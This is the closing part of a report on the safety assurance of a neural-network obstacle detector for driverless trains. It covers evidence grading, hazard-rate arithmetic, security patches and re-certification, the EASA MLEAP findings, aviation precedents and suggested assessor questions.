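| Clean backdoor scan | The network has no backdoor | Weak | Scanners miss some backdoors |
| Heat maps from a method that passed faithfulness tests | The network reacts to obstacles, not surroundings | Weak | A method can pass and still mislead |
| Untested heat maps, or changed attributions after retraining | Any of these claims | Fault-finding | They can suggest a test but not replace it |

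A grade describes how well a piece of evidence supports a particular claim. A valid signature, for example, is direct evidence that the network's file is unaltered, but hardly any evidence that the network has no backdoor.

The first row can be connected to the tolerable hazard rate:

dangerous failures per hour = obstacles per hour × share of obstacles for which the train brakes too late

Suppose a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours. If the developer replays 3,000 independent approaches and the train brakes in time in all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that it brakes late in fewer than 0.1% of approaches (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The dangerous failure rate is then below 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the highest rate allowed at safety integrity level 3. Level 4 would need about 30,000 approaches.

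This test is far more manageable than 34,000 years of running because it leaves out the empty track. But the obstacle rate needs its own evidence, and the test obstacles have to resemble those that trains will meet. The approaches also have to be independent, so filming the same dummy 3,000 times would not count as 3,000 tests.

The calculation also covers only accidental obstacles. Someone who deliberately leaves on the track an object with a printed pattern changes both numbers. The evidence about patterns is weak, so this part of the argument has to depend on the radar. A radar that is reliable at 150 metres allows a speed of only 59 km/h. At 100 km/h, with one second to react, it would have to be reliable at about 414 metres.

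Without such a radar, the developer should narrow the main claim. The train could run without a driver at up to 59 km/h, or at 100 km/h with a driver who remains responsible for watching the line.

### When a security fix invalidates the safety evidence

Suppose someone publishes a flaw that lets attackers take control of a train's onboard computer. The security team wants to install the fix that night, because the train is exposed until they do. But the assessor approved the exact software now running, so installing the fix would put the train outside its approved configuration.

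How much evidence the railway loses depends on what changes.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Communications software on a separate computer | Tests of the connection | Repeat those tests |
| A library that prepares images or runs the network | Timing, test results and proofs | Replay stored images and compare every output with the approved version's |
| New weights | Test results, certificates and explanations | Run at the speed the radar supports until the tests are complete |

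The AMLAS deployment stage applies to every update and requires evidence that a new library version doesn't compromise the safety requirements. The railway should agree with the assessor in advance which tests each kind of change requires, and keep the test environment ready to run. Running the detector on a separate computer from the communications software would also prevent many security fixes from affecting the approved evidence.

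The railway doesn't always control the update. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may change a language model without notice, so its user can't freeze the version that was assessed. This could affect the maintenance assistant that summarises inspection reports. The railway should either secure a fixed version by contract or have an engineer check every output that affects safety.

Openness also conflicts with security. An assessor needs the network's weights, the attack patterns that worked, the monitors' thresholds and the gaps in test coverage, but an attacker could use the same information to plan an attack. The railway can publish the main claims and operating limits, and let the assessor examine the attack details on an isolated computer. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of safety cases so that oversight bodies can compare systems. The registry would need the same separation,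 because otherwise one break-in could expose the weaknesses of every system in it.

Even with these restrictions, the safety argument shouldn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker may get hold of a scrapped unit.

### Are the methods practicable?

EASA's *MLEAP*, a two-year research project that ended in 2024, examined whether developers could meet EASA's expectations with existing methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested these methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions. Their conclusions are not EASA's official position.

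| What the developer has to show | What the project found |
|---|---|
| The data are complete and representative | Useful methods exist for tables and images, but none is sufficient alone and all need expert interpretation. Tests on speech data gave no helpful results |
| The model will work on new data | Mathematical bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks, but are inconclusive for deep ones |
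| The model is robust and stable | Formal proofs are practicable, but mostly for small regions around individual inputs |

The bounds in the second row limit how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data used to build it. They would be valuable for the train detector, which uses a deep network, but the project could draw no firm conclusion for this type of network. The developer therefore still depends on a large, independent test set.

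More than 15 factors affect whether data are complete and representative, and none of the tools the project tested could isolate even some of them. The project also warns developers to examine how errors are distributed, because two damage detectors could both be 95% accurate even if one spreads its errors evenly and the other misses nearly every lightning strike.

For robustness, the project recommends combining statistical tests, formal proofs and trials of the working system. It would consider relying on trials alone for functions of low criticality. Numalis sells a formal verification tool, so it has a commercial interest in how such tools are judged, but the project reported that most were still academic and that few could handle large networks.

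### Approved systems as precedents

Developers would like to cite a similar component that a regulator has already approved. In aviation, the closest candidates are camera systems that assist pilots. In December 2021, Daedalean applied for approval of one that detects other aircraft. In April 2022, the FAA and EASA each issued a document setting out certification issues specific to the project. Daedalean planned to certify the system at level C in 2023.

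In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to first approve systems that warn pilots they may overrun the runway, then systems that detect traffic. In an interview with Scerri, the developer Bas Gouverneur said that EASA and the FAA had both provided guidance on certifying machine learning and computer vision.

These accounts describe applications, plans and guidance, not approvals. EASA's September 2026 paper for other aviation authorities names no approved component either, though it is a policy overview, not a register of approved components. A developer who cites one of these systems as a precedent should provide the certificate, the assurance level, the operating limits and the evidence the regulator accepted.

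Even a genuine approval would only partly support the safety argument for the train detector, because these systems assist a pilot, while a driverless train has nobody at the front. A rail assessor could still see which tests and data records the regulator accepted and judge whether the same tests suit railways.

### What an assessor should ask

EASA's paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. The table adapts several to the train and adds others. The answers in the middle column may all be true, but none is enough.

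| Question | Answer that should not satisfy | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| What may the system decide, and what must nobody use it for? | "It improves awareness of the track." | Its exact function, with limits on speed, weather and line |
| How does the network's accuracy relate to the hazard? | "It is 99% accurate." | A calculation from errors per image to late braking per approach |
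| How independent are the test data? | "We held back a random 20% of the images." | Footage from other days and places, since neighbouring images are almost identical |
| How do you know the explanations are true? | "The heat maps highlight the obstacles." | Tests with planted faults, including the number of false alarms |
| Who tried to defeat the detector? | "It resisted every attack in a standard library." | Attacks designed for this system by people who had the weights |
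| What does the robustness certificate cover? | "The network is certified robust." | The permitted change in brightness steps, and the share of correct answers it covers |
| What can the supervisor do about an error? | "There is a human in the loop." | Results for planted misses, with the time available in service |
| What happens after an urgent update? | "We will test it again." | An agreed list of tests, and a safe way to run trains until they are complete |
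| What result would make you withdraw the claim? | "It has passed all its tests." | Limits for failures in service, and a named person who must act on them |
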